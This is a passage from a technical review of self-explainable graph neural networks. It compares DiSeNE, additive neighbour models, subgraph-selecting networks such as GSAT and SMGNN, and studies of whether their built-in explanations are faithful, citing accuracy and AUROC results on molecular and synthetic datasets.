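A family's weight alone doesn't determine its contribution. Suppose two families have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The network could produce exactly the same graph embedding with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 by multiplying the first family's vector by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5. The weights are therefore meaningful only together with the vectors' lengths and the classifier that follows.

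### One subgraph for each dimension

Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, keep a learned embedding but tie each of its dimensions to one part of the graph. Their method, DiSeNE, learns node embeddings h by predicting which nodes are linked. The probability of a link between nodes u and v is the sigmoid of

Σ h_d(u) h_d(v), where the sum runs over the dimensions d.

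Each dimension therefore adds its own term. To explain a dimension, DiSeNE keeps the edges for which that dimension's term is above its average over all edges. If the average is 1 and two linked nodes have the values 2 and 1.5 in that dimension, the product is 3, so the edge belongs to the dimension's subgraph.

Training adds a penalty when two dimensions rely on the same nodes. A model could avoid this penalty by leaving dimensions empty, so another term rewards spreading the embedding's total evenly across all dimensions.

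The researchers used a version of the F1 score to test how well each dimension's subgraph matched a known community, a group of densely linked nodes. On Cora, a citation network, the average score was 0.834 for DiSeNE with a graph-convolution encoder and 0.299 for an ordinary graph autoencoder. DiSeNE was slightly worse at link prediction, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.885, compared with 0.911 for the autoencoder. On a network of interacting proteins, the two were almost equal at link prediction (0.913 vs 0.916), but a method that reworks finished embeddings matched the communities better than DiSeNE did (0.569 vs 0.515).

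The subgraphs are particular regions of one large graph, not patterns that recur in many graphs. A dimension can represent a community in a citation network, but nothing in this training encourages a dimension to represent nitro groups across thousands of molecules. The real networks in the community test also had at most 28 communities for 128 dimensions, so each community could have its own dimension. On artificial graphs with 32 planted cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other), DiSeNE's explanations of predicted links generally matched the cliques better as the number of dimensions increased from 2 to 128.

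### One term for each neighbour

The tumour model of Xiao and colleagues makes its prediction by adding up a separate term for each neighbouring cell. For every pair of cells, a network uses their gene activity, the distance between them and whether they touch to compute a value and an attention weight for each gene. Each neighbour's term is its value times its weight, and the weights of all neighbours sum to 1.

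The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but each one also depends on the other neighbours. Suppose a cell has two neighbours with equal weights of 0.5 and values of 2 and 4. They contribute 1 and 2, so the prediction is 3. Without the second neighbour, the first has a weight of 1 and contributes 2, so the prediction falls to 2, rather than the 1 left by subtracting the second neighbour's contribution. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe each term as a contribution in the context of the observed neighbourhood. They also say that a term doesn't establish a biological influence, and that doing so requires laboratory experiments.

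The additive part predicted gene activity almost as well as the unrestricted part, but with correlations of only about 0.19, neither explained much. Additivity could reduce accuracy more where combinations matter, for example if a signal acts only when a second cell type is present. The unit is also a single cell, which would correspond to an atom in a molecule, so someone would still have to combine the atoms into functional groups.

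Ji and colleagues warn more generally that building explicit contributions into a network doesn't make them meaningful. Without further constraints, a contribution can reflect an accidental correlation or an interaction among several features.

Another additive network, GNAN, scored only 55.4% on Mutagenicity, 59.6% on PROTEINS and 23.5% on BBBP in the comparison by Geng and colleagues, with almost no variation between runs. The first two scores match the share of graphs in the larger class, and the third matches the share in the smaller class. GNAN apparently gave every graph in a dataset the same answer. This suggests that training failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how much additivity reduces accuracy.

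### Selecting a subgraph before predicting

Subgraph-selecting networks make the explanation part of the prediction. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe the usual design:

1. A first message-passing network computes node vectors and uses them to give every edge a score between 0 and 1.
2. A second stage passes messages over the same graph, with each edge weighted by its score.
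3. A readout and a classifier produce the prediction.

Training minimises the classification error plus β times a penalty on the selection. In a network called SMGNN, the penalty is the average edge score. If the network selects 6 of 25 edges with a score of 1 and gives the rest a score of 0, the penalty is 0.24. Another network, GSAT, instead limits how much information the selection carries about the original graph.

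On the BENZENE dataset, where the correct explanations are benzene rings, GSAT with a GIN encoder classified 91.5% of molecules correctly, and its edge scores had an AUROC of 0.907 against the correct edges. Geng and colleagues directly compared GIB, an older network of this type, with GIN and found that GIB was less accurate by 10.6 points on Mutagenicity and 6.1 points on NCI1.

Selecting part of a graph narrows down where the evidence lies, but it doesn't separate the contributions of the substructures within that part. If the selected part of a molecule contains a nitro group and a carboxyl group, a GIN encoder still merges both into one dense vector.

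### How the designs compare

The last two columns give each model's accuracy in per cent, with GIN's accuracy from the same study in brackets. A dash means there is no comparison.

| Model | Unit of explanation | Do contributions add up? | Is the unit fixed in advance? | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymGraph, decision tree | count of a local pattern | no, rules combine them | no, only the radius | 81.4 (83.0) | 76.8 (81.2) |
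| SymGraph, random forest | count of a local pattern | no | no, only the radius | 84.8 (83.0) | 84.7 (81.2) |
| GDLNN | presence of a mined pattern | no, an MLP combines them | no | 81.1 (81.0) | 83.3 (81.3) |
| Pattern families with graph networks | family of patterns | in the embedding only | yes | – | – |
| DiSeNE | region of one large graph | yes, before the sigmoid | no | – | – |
| Tumour model, additive part | neighbouring cell | yes | yes | – | – |
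| GIB | selected subgraph | no | no | 72.4 (83.0) | 75.1 (81.2) |

In this table, the models that use recurring substructures combine them in ways that don't add up, while those whose contributions add up to the prediction explain it with cells or regions. In principle, a model could use recurring substructures and still have contributions that add up. PathBoost adds up terms for recurring paths, although each term also depends on the path's prefixes. A linear model could use SymGraph's counts or GDLNN's patterns in the same way that the boiling-point model uses group counts, but neither paper's main comparison includes such a model.

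### Are built-in explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it contains what the prediction depended on. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several self-explainable networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. A network that selects a subgraph first may therefore still give unfaithful explanations, even though its classifier receives only the weighted graph.

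Rewarding small explanations can make them unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes the smallest subgraph that identifies the class from a faithful explanation, which has to include every cause of the prediction. Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group, and this molecule has two. The smallest explanation highlights only one of them. Removing that group leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is still there, so the highlighted group isn't necessary for the prediction. The paper proves that for some tasks, minimal explanations have no faithfulness.

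The paper's proposed remedy is a Dual-Channel GNN, which combines a subgraph-selecting network with a second channel that extracts readable rules. Training determines how much the prediction relies on each channel. In its experiments, even a simple version recovered short rules and performed at least as well as widely used self-explainable networks.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the network infers the label. The paper shows that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while producing such explanations.

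For example, the selector receives the whole molecule, so it can detect a nitro group itself. It could then highlight one carbon–carbon bond if it finds a nitro group and one carbon–oxygen bond if it doesn't. The classifier would only need to learn which bond means "mutagenic". Every prediction would be right, and the classifier would make the same prediction from the highlighted bond alone, but a chemist looking at that bond would see two carbons and no nitro group.

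Azzolin and colleagues found that such explanations can arise in ordinary training and that someone can also plant them deliberately, for example to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most existing faithfulness measures can miss them, but the researchers propose one that reliably marks them as unfaithful in both cases.

### Running the network on its own explanation

Another test feeds the selected subgraph back into the complete network and checks whether the network selects the same edges again. In the nitro group example, the second selection might well differ, because the subgraph includes the highlighted bond but not the group that led the network to select it.

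Tai and colleagues compared the two selections for four kinds of network on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs with planted patterns. Edges in the planted patterns kept roughly the same scores, but the scores of some other edges changed a lot.

They trace the changes to message passing in the selector. The selector scores each edge using the vectors of the two nodes the edge joins, and those vectors contain messages from the nodes' surroundings. In the second run, the surrounding edges have new weights, so the node vectors and the scores change too. An edge can therefore get a high score because of what is near it. The same mixing makes ordinary embeddings hard to read, and here it happens in the part of the network that produces the explanation.

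Tai and colleagues propose that only some edges change because training gives certain edges a stable positive or negative signal, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. They tested this on SMGNN by measuring whether an edge's score changed more when the scores of adjacent edges changed more. With a weak size penalty, this correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for those in the planted patterns. As the penalty grew, the important edges also depended on their surroundings. Accuracy was around 95% to 97% with weak penalties, about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

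The penalty is therefore hard to set. Tai and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that choosing the penalty by validation accuracy can make it too weak, which leaves irrelevant edges in the explanation. They also note, citing Azzolin and colleagues, that too strong a penalty can produce unfaithful explanations.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of edges that change between runs. If m is an edge's first score and Δ the absolute change in the second run, the corrected score is

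max(0, (1 − ηΔ) · m), where η sets the strength of the correction.

With η = 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4. An edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7, so it now ranks above the first edge. The method requires no retraining and adds about 4% to 6% to the computation.

With GIN encoders, Self-Denoising improved the match with the known patterns in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. The largest gain was for GAT on BENZENE, where its AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.874. GSAT's AUROC on the same dataset rose from 0.907 to 0.922. The results for faithfulness were mixed. On Mutagenicity, GAT's unfaithfulness score rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, which Tai and colleagues attribute to redundant edges and to altered scores unlike those the classifier saw in training. The earlier tests of attribution methods also showed that a closer match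 with the known pattern doesn't prove that the network relied on that pattern.
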